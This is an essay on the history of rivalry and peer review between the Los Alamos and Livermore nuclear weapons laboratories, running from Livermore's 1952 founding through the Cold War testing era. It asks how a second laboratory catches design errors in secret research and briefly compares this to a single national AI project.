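# Rival nuclear weapons laboratories as a check on error in secret research

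## Who can check a secret weapon design

Two laboratories in the United States design nuclear explosives. Los Alamos, in New Mexico, opened in 1943 to build the first atomic bombs. Livermore, in California, opened in 1952 as its competitor. For forty years the two competed for each new warhead, and nuclear tests showed whether a design worked. The country has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992, and each laboratory has become the main qualified critic of the other. Any secret research programme has trouble finding people able to check it, so how well the two laboratories catch each other's mistakes matters outside nuclear policy. A single project that did all of a country's most advanced work on artificial intelligence could have the same trouble.

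In open science, critics mostly don't have to be recruited, because any competent reader who spots a mistake in a published paper can object. Classification keeps such readers from seeing a warhead design. To check one, a person needs a security clearance, access to the data on that warhead (test records, computer models, inspections of stored weapons) and enough skill to have designed it. A government can grant clearance and access by administrative decision, but the skill has to be learned, and almost the only place to learn it is a laboratory that designs warheads.

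Congress ordered a study of the problem in its defence legislation for 2013, which led to the National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015). The NNSA, or National Nuclear Security Administration, is the agency that oversees the laboratories. The pool of possible reviewers is small. The members of the study's own committee all held clearances and had direct or indirect dealings with the laboratories they were judging. The committee defined a "peer" as an expert who is independent of a piece of work but could have carried it out. Even JASON, a group of cleared scientists who have reviewed weapons work many times, often falls short of that standard, since its members may come from other disciplines and could not have designed what they are reviewing.

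### Three laboratories and one owner

Los Alamos began as part of the wartime Manhattan Project, and its scientists produced the first nuclear devices within about two years. Sandia, the third laboratory, grew out of Los Alamos. In 1945 Los Alamos formed Z Division to handle ordnance engineering, non-nuclear testing and liaison with the military, and placed it on Sandia Base near Albuquerque. Running the group from Los Alamos proved inefficient, so in 1949 a separate Sandia Corporation, managed by the telephone company AT&T, took over. Livermore was founded in 1952, partly because Edward Teller and others thought Los Alamos was doing too little on the hydrogen bomb.

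Only Los Alamos and Livermore design the nuclear explosive package, the part of a warhead that produces the nuclear explosion. Sandia is responsible for what surrounds it: the radar, the neutron generator, the arming, fuzing and firing system, the controls on use, and the fit between the warhead and the missile or aircraft that carries it. In 1956 Sandia opened a branch next to Livermore, which gave each design laboratory an engineering partner of its own. From then on two teams, one in New Mexico and one in California, competed for new weapons. They were never wholly separate, because both relied on the same component groups in Albuquerque, where one group designed everyone's radars and another designed everyone's neutron generators.

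The federal government owns all three sites. The Atomic Energy Commission was their first peacetime sponsor, and the Department of Energy later took over that role, which it now carries out through its agency, NNSA. None of these agencies has run the laboratories directly. NNSA's *System of Management and Operating Contracts* traces the practice of hiring contractors to run them to the Manhattan Project, when the Army's Corps of Engineers used contracts to attract scientific talent, and to the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made the practice law. The National Research Council's *Managing for High-Quality Science and Engineering at the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2013) says that under these contracts the government decides what it needs, pays for the work and owns the buildings, while a contractor operates the laboratory.

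For 54 years, rival weapon designers at Los Alamos and Livermore worked for the same employer. The University of California took on Los Alamos in 1943 and Livermore in 1952, according to its *UC National Laboratories*. It managed both alone until companies in which it was one of several partners took over Los Alamos in 2006 and Livermore in October 2007. *LLNL contract* (Physics Today, 2007) described the winning team at Livermore as almost identical to the one that had won Los Alamos. The chief difference was that Bechtel led the Livermore team and the university led the Los Alamos team. Los Alamos has since changed hands again, and the two sets of partners now differ more, but the university is still a member of both Triad, the company that runs Los Alamos (NNSA, 2022), and the company that runs Livermore (Department of Energy, *DOE/NNSA Site Facility Management Contracts*, 2026).

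The laboratories were rivals within one state programme. They answered to the same sponsor and supplied the same armed forces, so neither was well placed to object if the sponsor asked for the wrong thing. But a common owner can make one competitor open its files to the other, whereas private firms would go to court to protect their trade secrets.

### What designers learned from a test

The United States carried out 1,032 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992, 815 of them underground, by the National Academies' count. Most tested only the nuclear explosive package rather than the complete warhead. The Academies' committee thinks many of the tests would be better called "experiments", since designers were trying out new ideas and a number of the devices did not perform as expected. Some results differed strikingly from the best predictions of the time.

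A test showed whether a design worked, regardless of what anyone at either laboratory thought. It also provided data for correcting the computer models, so that designers could estimate how a weapon would behave in conditions they had never tried. Because they could test their designs, the laboratories had less reason to review each other's work. Reviews were less frequent and less formal than they are now, and were especially likely after a test had failed.

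The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons under a moratorium in 1992, and stopped developing new warheads at the same time. It signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but the Senate has never ratified it. In 1995 President Clinton announced what became stockpile stewardship, the programme that maintains existing warheads by experiment and simulation without nuclear explosions. Its weakness is that the people whose judgement is in question also write the simulations, and the only full nuclear test results they can check them against are decades old.

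A second laboratory helps check a design because it has different tools. Los Alamos and Livermore use different computer codes and different physical models, including different descriptions of how plutonium behaves under pressure. According to the National Academies, both laboratories tend to trust a result when two teams start from different assumptions and reach similar answers. When the answers disagree, the teams look for the reason and usually end up with a better model. Agreement between models is still weaker evidence than a nuclear test, since both models can be wrong, and the National Academies committee says that peer review is no substitute for weapons tests.

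The committee also says, however, that nuclear testing would have revealed few if any of the problems in its list of successful reviews. A test shows whether one device worked, but designers still have to work out why, and they learn little about how a similar device will perform after decades in storage. This is a fair point about ageing weapons, but it is weaker as a general comparison of review and testing, because the list includes an error in Sandia's electronics and a way to save money on a bomb refurbishment, which nobody would have expected a nuclear test to reveal. Review and testing seem to catch partly different mistakes, so some mistakes have been harder to catch since testing ended.

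The moratorium has become less secure. In October 2025, President Trump ordered nuclear weapons tests to resume "on an equal basis" with other countries. In March 2026, a senior State Department official told the Senate that the government had not decided what a testing programme would look like, and he did not rule out underground explosions (The Straits Times, *Top US official does not rule out resuming underground nuclear weapons tests*). In August, the United Nations' disarmament chief warned that any resumption could set off reciprocal tests and an arms race (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). The underground blast in Nevada that NNSA (2026) announced on 30 September used chemical explosives and was intended to improve detection of small nuclear tests.

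### Review and competition

People at the laboratories use "review" to mean anything from a chat with a colleague to a formal investigation, so the National Academies committee defined terms for the different kinds. The distinctions matter when assessing a claim that a rival laboratory caught a mistake.

In traditional peer review, experts who could have done the work themselves examine it. The two design laboratories had long disagreed about the properties of plutonium, which they derive by fundamentally different methods. Each method fitted only some of the data. An intensive joint comparison showed where each method went wrong, settled several old disagreements and reduced the uncertainty in both laboratories' simulations.

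An independent assessment goes further, because the second team repeats the analysis with its own tools instead of reading the first team's version. Under a reform that began in 2008, a team at Livermore evaluates Los Alamos warheads with its own computer models and reports to the director of Los Alamos, who uses its findings in his yearly letter on the state of those weapons. Los Alamos does the same for Livermore's warheads.

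A red team has a narrower job than an ordinary reviewer. It looks for serious flaws, and it starts from the suspicion that something is wrong with the work. Since 2003 the law has required a red team in each yearly assessment. Its members come from all three laboratories, and they challenge the assumptions behind the assessments before the directors write their letters.

Outside expert review brings in people who know some part of the subject well but could not have done the whole job. In the best example from the committee's report, Los Alamos and Livermore disagreed about how plutonium ages, and each was designing experiments on it. Someone who had worked on nuclear fuel, but never on weapons, suggested a better approach, and both laboratories adopted it. The committee lists this as a benefit of external peer review, though the person was not a peer by its own definitions. The case suggests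 that people from outside a rival design laboratory can also contribute.

The committee says outright that design competition is not a type of peer review. In a competition, independent teams offer rival designs for the same requirement and the sponsor chooses one. In the contest for the W88, a warhead of the later Cold War, the requirement stressed small size with a reliable yield, and both laboratories managed notable reductions in size. Competition gives designers a strong reason to think of something new, but it doesn't assign anyone to check the other team's calculations. This hardly mattered while nuclear testing continued, because a flawed design was likely to fail its test in Nevada. Without tests, a sponsor who holds a competition but no review has to choose between two unproven designs.

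Competition helps supply qualified reviewers. If a peer is someone who could have done the work, review depends on people continuing to do that work. The committee was worried that too few would, and found that the laboratories had held no full design competition for a nuclear explosive package since 1992. In a full competition the winners go on to build a prototype, whereas a design study ends with paper and simulations. In 2015 the National Academies expected the number of staff with first-hand experience of design and nuclear testing to reach zero "in the next decade or so". If that forecast was right, few of the people who now review warheads at either laboratory have ever seen a nuclear explosion prove their own prediction wrong.

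Official accounts understate how hard it is to tell how much of the checking depends on having two design laboratories. Each of the three laboratories takes part in about 800 reviews of weapons work a year, and about half of these are wholly internal. The evidence on what the reviews achieve also comes largely from the laboratories, which had strong reason to remember the successes. They chose the speakers who briefed the committee and supplied most of its examples.

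In one of those examples, several staff at Sandia missed a mathematical error in the design of a safety signal, part of the system that arms and fires a warhead. Sandia relies heavily on its own staff for review because it has no counterpart in the United States with the same range of skills. A reviewer from the Atomic Weapons Establishment, Britain's nuclear weapons laboratory, found the error despite not having worked on weapons systems, and the US Air Force then made changes to reduce the risk. The rivalry between Los Alamos and Livermore played no part in the discovery, but it did depend on a second institution with cleared staff. A sharper colleague at Sandia might have caught the error too, and nobody can now find out. Most of the cases in which the two design laboratories take credit for correcting each other are uncertain in the same way. Judging each case requires asking who found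 the error, how they found it, and whether anyone would have found it without a second laboratory.

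## The founding of Livermore in 1952

The second laboratory came out of a dispute over the hydrogen bomb. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, most of the American responses under discussion would have expanded existing work. *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* lists several, such as finding more fissionable material, building more atomic bombs and adapting them to more kinds of delivery vehicle. A much more radical proposal was to develop a hydrogen bomb as fast as possible. This weapon was based on an untested principle and might prove 1,000 times as powerful as the bombs of 1945. The Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee, a panel of scientists chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, opposed the proposal. President Truman nevertheless announced on 31 January 1950 that the country would develop the hydrogen bomb,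 and the job fell to Los Alamos.

Edward Teller, the physicist who had pushed hardest for the hydrogen bomb, thought Los Alamos was pursuing it too slowly. He offered to stay there if Norris Bradbury, the director, would put him in charge of a separate division for work on the bomb. In March 1951 Bradbury told the Commission that most of his scientists would rather have Teller remain in Chicago than see the laboratory reorganized to suit him. The exchange appears in *Notes for Chapter Fourteen*, the archival notes to Gregg Herken's history *Brotherhood of the Bomb*. Teller's campaign for a second laboratory therefore followed a failed attempt to get his own division at Los Alamos.

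That spring Teller sent Gordon Dean, the Commission's chairman, a 13-page plan for a new site. He preferred Boulder, Colorado, and wanted to start with 50 scientists and four to five million dollars for equipment in the first year. Enrico Fermi, a physicist and close friend of Teller's, said drily that Teller had very little grasp of what it takes to turn a brilliant idea into a finished weapon. Teller left Los Alamos that autumn, and later wrote that he could not decently argue for a second laboratory while he worked at the first.

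### The arguments for and against

The armed services' complaint was simpler than Teller's. They thought Los Alamos had too much to do. The Air Force wanted very large bombs, while the Army, after its losses in Korea, wanted small ones to use against enemy formations, and so did the Navy. Tom Ramos says in *The Second Weapons Lab* that these demands strained the laboratory's resources and led the services to think the country needed a second one. Ramos has written a sympathetic book on Livermore's early years, but the argument that Los Alamos was overloaded doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of Teller.

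Opponents replied that few people understood the work and most of them were already at Los Alamos. A new laboratory would take some of them away and compete for scarce nuclear materials while the hydrogen bomb was still unfinished. Opponents could also deny that Los Alamos was stalling, since most of its staff worked a six-day week from March 1950 until the end of 1951. Shortages of computing power and of tritium, a fuel for the bomb, were among the obstacles. *Fission before Fusion and the Rarity of Atoms*, a chapter of Fitzpatrick's thesis on the project, points out that Teller recognised both problems as clearly as his colleagues did. In March 1951 Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a workable approach to replace Teller's first design, and by October the General Advisory Committee was recommending a test.

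The argument that a second laboratory would speed up work on the hydrogen bomb looks weak in hindsight. Los Alamos set off the first hydrogen bomb in November 1952, two months after Livermore opened and too soon for the new laboratory to have made much difference. The threat of a rival may have hurried Los Alamos along, but that effect is hard to separate from the other pressures on it.

In September 1951, estimates of the power of that first bomb ranged from one to fifty megatons, and Bradbury gave even odds that it would fail outright. That uncertainty gave the government good reason to want a second team to check the calculations. This was a better argument for a new laboratory than the pace of the work, which the campaign for one concentrated on.

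### How the Commission gave way

Teller put his case to the General Advisory Committee in December 1951, and the committee turned him down. Oppenheimer did not mention the subject in his written summary of the meeting. Thomas Murray, one of the five commissioners, then approached Ernest Lawrence, who ran the University of California's Radiation Laboratory in Berkeley. Lawrence had argued for the hydrogen bomb since the Soviet test, and he liked the idea of expanding his laboratory into weapons work.

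He also had a site for it. Hacker (1993), in *Creating the Nuclear Weapons Laboratory at Livermore*, traces the site to a giant particle accelerator that Lawrence had persuaded the Commission to build in 1950 to make scarce nuclear materials. The machine was too big for Berkeley, so it went to an empty naval air station at Livermore, about forty miles away. It never ran without trouble, prospectors found large uranium deposits in Colorado that removed much of the need for it, and the Commission cancelled the programme in August 1952. A Berkeley team under Herbert York and Hugh Bradner had also used the base to prepare instruments for measuring a Los Alamos test in the Pacific in May 1951, and the measurements were a complete success.

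Lawrence could therefore offer a working site and a group of young physicists who did not have to come from Los Alamos. Oppenheimer and Dean later testified that this helped change their minds. Dean recalled "a whole raft of young imaginative fellows". Their testimony suggests that staffing had been a large part of the objection. But Oppenheimer was testifying at a hearing on his own security clearance, where his opponents accused him of obstructing the hydrogen bomb, so he had reason to make his earlier opposition sound practical.

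The pressure for a second laboratory came from the Air Force. David Griggs, its chief scientist, invited Teller onto an Air Force advisory board and introduced him to the board's chairman, General Jimmy Doolittle. In March 1952 Griggs and Doolittle arranged for Teller to brief Robert Lovett, the Secretary of Defense. Ernie Plesset, an analyst from the research organisation RAND who had once worked for Griggs, went with Teller. According to *Brotherhood of the Bomb*, Griggs drafted Lovett's memo on the matter. Teller then briefed a subcommittee of the National Security Council with Dean present. "Teller has end-runned it again," Dean wrote in his diary, adding that the senior officials didn't know what the argument was about.

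The Air Force was also trying to start its own weapons laboratory near Chicago, though Griggs had to ask Pentagon lawyers whether that was legal. Dean committed himself to a second laboratory and turned to Lawrence. On 27 May 1952 the Commission decided to ask the University of California for help with the hydrogen bomb programme, and the university accepted a month later.

### A laboratory without a charter

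The Commission had made a modest request, asking the university to develop instruments and test components. York, whom Lawrence had chosen to organise the laboratory, planned at first for a staff of 81. They would mainly measure Los Alamos tests, but York's June 1952 proposal to Bradbury also said that they would contribute to "longer range development of new ideas".

Teller thought this was a charade to convince the Pentagon it had its second laboratory. He threatened to quit unless Livermore got a clear mandate to design hydrogen bombs. Lawrence talked him out of leaving, and Dean, who did not want to antagonise Teller's admirers in the Pentagon, agreed to let the laboratory take part in thermonuclear work.

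Livermore opened on 2 September 1952 with York in charge. It had 123 employees, about 50 of them still in Berkeley, and a planned budget of $600,000. Six days later Dean said the Commission could not write a specific charter for the laboratory. According to Ramos, Dean's concerns became an unwritten rule that Livermore should not compete with Los Alamos for staff or scarce materials and should not duplicate its designs.

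Later accounts make Livermore's founding purpose sound more settled than it was. In an anniversary book, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2022) says that York and his young colleagues set out to be a "new ideas" laboratory. York's June proposal supports that, although in it new ideas came second to measuring other people's bombs. The National Academies go further and say that Livermore was "chartered" to work on designs that were deliberately different from those of Los Alamos but competitive with them. That fairly describes what the laboratory became, but in September 1952 the chairman of the Commission could not say what its charter was.

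### Hacker and Francis on the origins

The traditional account centers on Teller. In Washington Monthly's version, Teller became convinced that Bradbury, an ally of the cautious Oppenheimer, was not dedicated enough to the hydrogen bomb, and with Lawrence's help he persuaded Congress to create a second laboratory. Hacker calls such accounts "partisan, highly colored, and incomplete" without calling them wrong. He starts the story in 1949 instead of 1951, continues it to 1954, and gives much more credit to Lawrence and York. In his account, Teller and the Air Force created a demand that the Commission could no longer resist, and Lawrence's half-used air base gave the Commission a cheap way to comply.

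In her doctoral thesis, *Warhead politics* (1995), Sybil Francis asks why two laboratories with essentially identical missions designed weapons so differently. She attributes the difference to military demand, congressional support for competition, the informal rule against duplication and Livermore's position as the "second lab". She holds that the founding in 1952 effectively established the two-laboratory system, whereas Hacker thinks Livermore could then only aspire to be a rival. Francis is also quoted in Philosophy of Science Portal's *Laid-Back in the Lab, Maybe, but They Spurred the Weapons Race* (2011) as saying that the second laboratory was meant to compete with Los Alamos and create new ideas.

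The two accounts are compatible if the founders wanted different things. From the start, Teller wanted a laboratory that would compete with Los Alamos, whereas the Commission had agreed to one that would assist it. Hacker has better evidence of what the government approved in 1952, because he works from the planning papers and the Commission's decision. Francis explains more of what happened afterwards. Both had ties to Livermore, Hacker as its historian and Francis through an affiliation during her research.

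Another of Ramos's objections to the traditional account is that a physicist from Chicago would have needed someone to get him in to see the Secretary of Defense. He names Griggs as that person, and the archival notes in *Brotherhood of the Bomb* support this. He also thinks Lawrence influenced events through Griggs, an old colleague, but concedes that he knows of no record of their conversations.

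### The failed tests of 1953 and 1954

Livermore's first three nuclear tests failed. Teller, who was in charge of design, chose to begin with a uranium compound instead of the usual metal because he hoped to learn something useful for the hydrogen bomb. York mainly wanted the laboratory to gain experience with testing, and Teller's idea seemed as good as any.

The first device exploded in Nevada on 31 March 1953 and the second on 11 April. Physics and History's *Oops, Livermore fizzles* (2020), an entry on Ramos's blog, says the designers had expected the equivalent of one or two thousand tons of TNT but that the first device produced about eighty. Tri-Valley CAREs' *Before Above-Ground Testing Was Banned* (2025), a watchdog group's table, gives about 200 tons for each device. The first explosion was so weak that it left the bottom of the device's 300-foot tower standing.

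The third failure, in the Pacific on 7 April 1954, was Livermore's first test of a thermonuclear device. Teller had returned to a concept that predated the breakthrough of March 1951, even though Los Alamos had already shown that the newer approach worked. Physics and History's *Koon* (2020) says that Ramos and physicists who had worked with Teller could not be sure why he did so. Livermore had prepared two versions, one close to Teller's original concept and one that the designers had changed as their calculations improved. It tested the changed version first, and the result fell far short of expectations. York then cancelled the other test, which angered Teller.

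The National Academies treat these failures as evidence that Livermore was taking a fresh look at weapons design. They are weak evidence of that, because inexperience can also cause failures, and Hacker describes novices reworking ideas that Los Alamos had passed over.

Bartman (2023), in *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory*, an article in a Los Alamos magazine, says that Los Alamos scientists were "gleeful" about the failures in 1953, partly because the press had wrongly credited Livermore with the first hydrogen bomb. Ramos dates a similar press error to 1954, after a successful series of Los Alamos tests. Bradbury had opposed the second laboratory and predicted that it would lack the expertise to design and test nuclear devices. He now asked where the new ideas were and urged the Commission to confine the laboratory to taking measurements at Los Alamos tests.

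Bradbury, at Los Alamos, had predicted failure, and he was right about the first three tests. But his prediction was about the people at Livermore and did not identify a flaw in any particular design. Los Alamos may have been able to identify one. Ramos says that Richard Feynman had struggled to evaluate the same kind of fuel during the Manhattan Project, and that in 1953 the designers still lacked basic data on how it behaved. Neither Hacker nor Ramos describes anyone at Los Alamos examining the Livermore designs before the tests and finding the flaw. The explosions in Nevada exposed it.

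Livermore also did not catch the worst mistake Los Alamos made in these years. On the first test of the 1954 Pacific series, Los Alamos designers treated one of the materials in their device as inert when it was not, and the explosion reached about 15 megatons, much more than they had expected. Fallout drifted over inhabited islands. About 200 Marshall Islanders, as well as military personnel, needed treatment for radiation burns, and a fisherman from a contaminated Japanese boat later died of radiation poisoning. Livermore was helping to measure the Los Alamos tests in that series, but Ramos does not suggest that anyone at Livermore had questioned the prediction.

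After the Pacific failure, Bradbury again proposed making Livermore subordinate to Los Alamos in weapons design. Isidor Rabi, who had temporarily replaced Oppenheimer as chairman of the General Advisory Committee, called Livermore's work "amateurish" and agreed that it should play only a supporting role. Rabi's criticism was partly technical, but the hearing on Oppenheimer's clearance began the same month, and Ramos thinks Rabi was also getting back at Lawrence for his part in the affair. Neither Bradbury nor Rabi was a disinterested adviser to a government trying to decide how good Livermore was.

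It is unclear how close Livermore came to losing its independence. Ramos thinks one more failure might have given its enemies the excuse to shut it down. Hacker thinks the failures had little effect on its growth, since by 1954 the staff had passed a thousand and the budget had doubled in a year to $14 million. The budget is stronger evidence than the mood in Washington, but a large laboratory could still have ended up working for Los Alamos.

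The recovery came from inside Livermore. With Lawrence, Teller and York all ill, Harold Brown, aged 27, and John Foster, aged 32, took over the weapons programme and announced that it would no longer follow the course Teller had set. Teller later recalled that committees started work and that the laboratory had no more failures after the one in the Pacific. Livermore had its first success on 1 March 1955, with a device that yielded the equivalent of about 7,000 tons of TNT. Science & Technology Review's *A Short History of the Laboratory at Livermore* (1998) says the results of 1955 and 1956 finally gave the laboratory a plausible claim to be a weapon designer.

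### Was Livermore meant to catch errors?

The plans of 1951 and 1952 show little sign that Livermore was meant to check for errors at Los Alamos. As Herken and Hacker describe them, Teller wanted a place to develop hydrogen bombs, York planned for measurements and new ideas, and the Commission asked for instruments and component tests. The measurements came closest to a check, since they showed what had happened when a Los Alamos device exploded. But Los Alamos had wanted that help, and measuring a test is different from looking for mistakes in a design beforehand.

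The unwritten rule against duplication worked against checking, because an independent assessment deliberately duplicates work. In 1952 the Commission could not spare the people or materials for that, and it could rely on nuclear tests to expose bad designs. The rule also encouraged Livermore to develop different methods, which made it a more useful reviewer decades later, but that benefit was probably unintended.

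Of Livermore's founders, Teller came closest to arguing that a second laboratory would guard against error. In *Starting Livermore*, recorded in June 1996, he says that science normally depends on wide discussion, which secrecy had limited to a few people. He thought two competing groups would "make the wrong decision much less likely". The wrong decision he had in mind was abandoning the hydrogen bomb. He was describing protection against a single laboratory dropping a promising idea, and did not mention laboratories checking each other's calculations. His account is consistent with how he behaved in 1951, but he gave it more than forty years later, and elsewhere in the recordings he misdates the 1954 Pacific failure to 1952.

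The National Academies wrote in 2015 that founding a second laboratory had reduced "the risk of groupthink or blind spots". This effect is plausible, and Teller's complaint about Los Alamos was in a sense about a blind spot. But it is an incomplete account of why the Commission acted, because it leaves out the Air Force, the overloaded staff at Los Alamos and an empty naval base in California. The idea that the laboratories should check each other predates the end of nuclear testing. By Bartman's account, Teller remarked during a dispute in the 1970s that the two laboratories needed each other "to keep each other honest", about twenty years after he had helped to found the second one.

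## Design competition while weapons were tested, 1955 to 1992

The National Academies committee counts more than 50 formal design competitions between Los Alamos and Livermore during the Cold War. In each competition, two qualified teams worked on the same problem, but neither was responsible for checking the other's design.

### How a competition ran

A competition began when the Department of Defense wrote a list of requirements for the new warhead, known as its military characteristics. *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture*, by three Livermore managers (Miller, Brown and Alonso, 1987), gives their order of priority in the 1980s. Nuclear safety came first, followed by size and weight, with reliability and yield lower down. The designers also had to allow for everything a warhead might meet between storage and target, including extreme temperatures and enemy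 defences.

The project then moved through numbered phases that the Defense and Energy departments had agreed on. *Nuclear Weapons Databook* (Cochran, Arkin and colleagues, 1987) lists a concept study, a joint feasibility study, a design and cost study, development engineering, production engineering, first production, mass production and retirement. According to *Reliable Replacement Warhead*, an unsigned reference page, the laboratories competed in the feasibility study. The Energy Department then awarded the project to one of them, which carried out the design and cost study. The warhead got its number only when development engineering began.

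According to the National Academies, the competitions went beyond a contest on paper to include engineering, building and testing a prototype, and all the participants learned something from each step. Both descriptions could be right if the laboratories came to the feasibility study with devices they had already tested, though neither source contains this explanation.

Miller and colleagues say that limited money and staff usually kept even a successful weapon design to fewer than ten nuclear tests over its whole life. Designers built generous margins into a new device, so its first test usually went as they predicted. Problems tended to appear later, when they trimmed the device to fit its missile or tested it at extreme temperatures. Competition over size and weight rewarded that trimming, and probably left some designs with less margin for error. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that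 designing close to the limit saved money on missiles and submarines but made warheads more complex and more dependent on nuclear tests.

The winning laboratory remained responsible for its warhead in service. When a test fell short, the laboratories shared the results and looked for the flaw together. Otherwise they seldom reviewed each other's work. The best-known review of the period was Los Alamos's review of Livermore's X-ray laser.

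### Why rivals seldom checked each other

The influences Francis identified, such as military demand and the informal rule against duplication, help explain why the rivalry produced new designs more readily than it produced criticism.

Each new missile or aircraft the military ordered gave the laboratories another design to compete for. Livermore won the contract for the Titan intercontinental missile, according to Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Nineteen*. As the newcomer, Livermore gained little by offering the services something Los Alamos could already supply, and the rule against duplication discouraged it from trying. Its best chance was to promise a warhead that Los Alamos had not thought of or had considered too risky. Support in Congress presumably made it harder to merge the laboratories or put one under the other, as Bradbury had wanted in 1954.

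The competition gave designers little reason to repeat the other laboratory's calculations. A laboratory got work by winning the next competition, and it gained little beyond embarrassing its rival if it found a fault in a warhead the rival had already been chosen to design.

Scientists at each laboratory had some motive to embarrass the other. A Livermore scientist joked to the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson in the late 1980s that "The Soviets are the competition, but Los Alamos is the enemy." Bartman, who reports the joke, says that scientists at the two laboratories sometimes questioned each other's work in public. Gusterson told Washington Monthly that if he wanted to hear what was wrong with a big machine at one laboratory, he would ask people at the other. Such gossip is useful to an outsider, but it is no substitute for an independent assessment, because it depends on who happens to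 know what and nobody has to answer it.

### The Polaris warhead

Polaris, the Navy's first submarine-launched ballistic missile, is the best example of competition producing new ideas. In the summer of 1956 the Navy held a study of undersea warfare called Project Nobska. Teller startled the participants by saying that within five years Livermore could design a one-megaton warhead small enough for a submarine-launched missile. According to Bartman, the warhead would have to be less than a tenth the size of any existing one with that yield. Livermore's first successful test had been only the year before.

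The Navy deployed the first Polaris missiles in 1960 with Livermore's warhead, the W47. Bartman says that the W47 was a turning point in warhead design and that events justified Teller's audacity. He was writing in a Los Alamos magazine, so he had no obvious reason to flatter Livermore. The National Academies likewise credit competition with making thermonuclear weapons small enough for submarine-launched missiles.

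Los Alamos might also have produced such a warhead, perhaps a few years later. But the laboratory that most needed to distinguish itself made the promise, and the Navy could plan a submarine force around that promise. Francis's account of the incentives fits this case well.

The W47 was also one of the least reliable warheads of its time. When the United States stopped testing in 1958, Livermore had not yet found a design in which an accidental detonation of the chemical explosive at one point could never cause a nuclear explosion. The moratorium lasted until 1961 and prevented the tests Livermore needed to develop one, so the laboratory fitted a mechanical safety device instead. Other weapons already used similar devices, and Miller and colleagues say the designers had every confidence in the warhead.

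The device corroded, and inspectors who sampled warheads from the stockpile found many in which the mechanism would not finish arming. A large fraction of the W47s would have been duds, and the number was growing as the warheads aged. Livermore replaced the part of the warhead that contained the device with one already known to be safe, and used a nuclear test to certify the new version.

The W47 had two other faults. Maintenance crews found its nuclear material corroding, and a nuclear test of the effects of missile defences showed that one of its materials was vulnerable. Miller and colleagues credit Los Alamos with none of these discoveries. A reviewer there might have asked in 1960 whether the safety device would last, but could not have seen corrosion that took time to develop.

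### Other errors that the rival did not prevent

The most harmful error of the testing years spread fallout over the Marshall Islands in March 1954. Los Alamos had predicted a yield of about 6 megatons for the test, Castle Bravo, less than half the actual yield, and learned of its mistake from the explosion. Livermore was not responsible for checking the prediction. If it had repeated the calculation, it would have caught the error only by doubting the assumption that one material in the device was inert, because a different computer code with the same assumption would have given much the same wrong answer.

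The pause of 1958 to 1961 is more informative, because the laboratories had to work without tests for three years. Seven new designs entered the stockpile during the pause. Miller and colleagues say that four of the 24 designs in the 1961 stockpile turned out to have problems that only further tests could resolve. Five of the ten designs deployed between then and 1964 developed such problems.

One of them was the W52, Los Alamos's warhead for the Army's Sergeant missile. In 1959, when the warhead was nearly ready for production, two accidental explosions at Los Alamos killed six people, and the laboratory switched to a less sensitive explosive. It could not test the change during the pause in nuclear testing, so it relied on calculations and non-nuclear experiments. It was confident enough in them not to test the warhead as soon as the pause ended. The W52 entered the stockpile in April 1962.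 When Los Alamos finally tested it, it gave only a fraction of the expected yield, too little for military use. The designers corrected it and successfully tested a new version within three months.

An independent assessment would have had its best chance here, because Los Alamos had made one specific change and was relying on calculations that Livermore could have repeated. But Miller and colleagues mention no such check. They also do not think better calculations would have been enough. Even in 1987, they say, experienced designers would not change a warhead's explosive without a nuclear test.

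Analysts found one serious fault without a new test. Soon after the testing pause began, a review of the latest data on the B28, a Los Alamos bomb, showed that earlier safety tests had not covered the worst case. The Strategic Air Command suspended its missions with the bomb in Europe at a time of high international tension. Los Alamos already had data from an earlier test of a safer design, so production could shift to that. Miller and colleagues do not say who did the analysis, so the case does not show whether finding the fault required a rival laboratory.

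The two laboratories also made the same error. Both could calculate how fast a radioactive component would decay, but they misjudged how much the decay would affect the explosion. Los Alamos tested a B43 bomb in an aged condition to see whether it could extend the bomb's life, and got half the expected yield. Livermore also got half the expected yield when it tested its W45, a warhead for several short-range weapons, under aged conditions. Miller and colleagues list six Los Alamos weapons and one Livermore weapon with this problem. If either laboratory had asked the other for a second opinion in 1960, it might well have received false reassurance. Tests of aged weapons revealed the problem, and the laboratories then changed their maintenance procedures.

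By 1987, problems that involved nuclear testing after deployment had affected 6 of Livermore's 16 designs since 1958 and 9 of Los Alamos's 25, more than a third in each case. These figures don't show that either laboratory was clearly more careful. Miller and colleagues trace the discoveries to nuclear tests, inspections and later analysis, and never credit the rival laboratory with one. They were arguing for more testing, so they had reason to emphasise what tests had found. But all three worked at Livermore, so they had little reason to leave out a case in which Livermore had caught a Los Alamos mistake.

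### Rosengren, Kidder and the need for tests

In the 1980s these defects became evidence in the debate over whether the United States could accept a complete ban on nuclear tests. According to von Hippel's *Nuclear Warhead Safety and the CTB*, opponents of a ban mainly argued until 1978 that the Soviet Union could hide small explosions. When that problem seemed close to being solved, they turned to the reliability of old warheads.

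Jack Rosengren argued in an unclassified 1983 study, *Some Little-Publicized Difficulties with a Nuclear Freeze*, that past experience showed a test ban would severely weaken the country's ability to keep a reliable stockpile. Opponents of a ban often cited the study. Ray Kidder, a weapons physicist at Livermore, examined its examples in *Evaluation of the 1983 Rosengren report*. After Rosengren defended his study, Kidder answered him in *Stockpile reliability and nuclear test bans*.

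Kidder sorted the examples into two groups. In his view, the W45, W47 and W52 had entered the stockpile without adequate testing, so they showed the danger of deploying a poorly tested warhead. The problems with the W56, W58 and W68 had required no nuclear tests to find or correct. He concluded that none of the six showed that a thoroughly tested warhead needed further tests.

He had earlier been less sure. In a letter to the magazine Physics Today, Kidder (1983) said he did not know whether the existing warheads were robust enough to last with only inspection, repair and remanufacture, but he said they could and should be. Norris Bradbury, the retired director of Los Alamos, and the physicists Richard Garwin and Carson Mark evidently thought they already were. But Physics Today (1983) quotes Livermore's director, Roger Batzel, as saying that the deterrent could not stay credible for long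 without nuclear testing.

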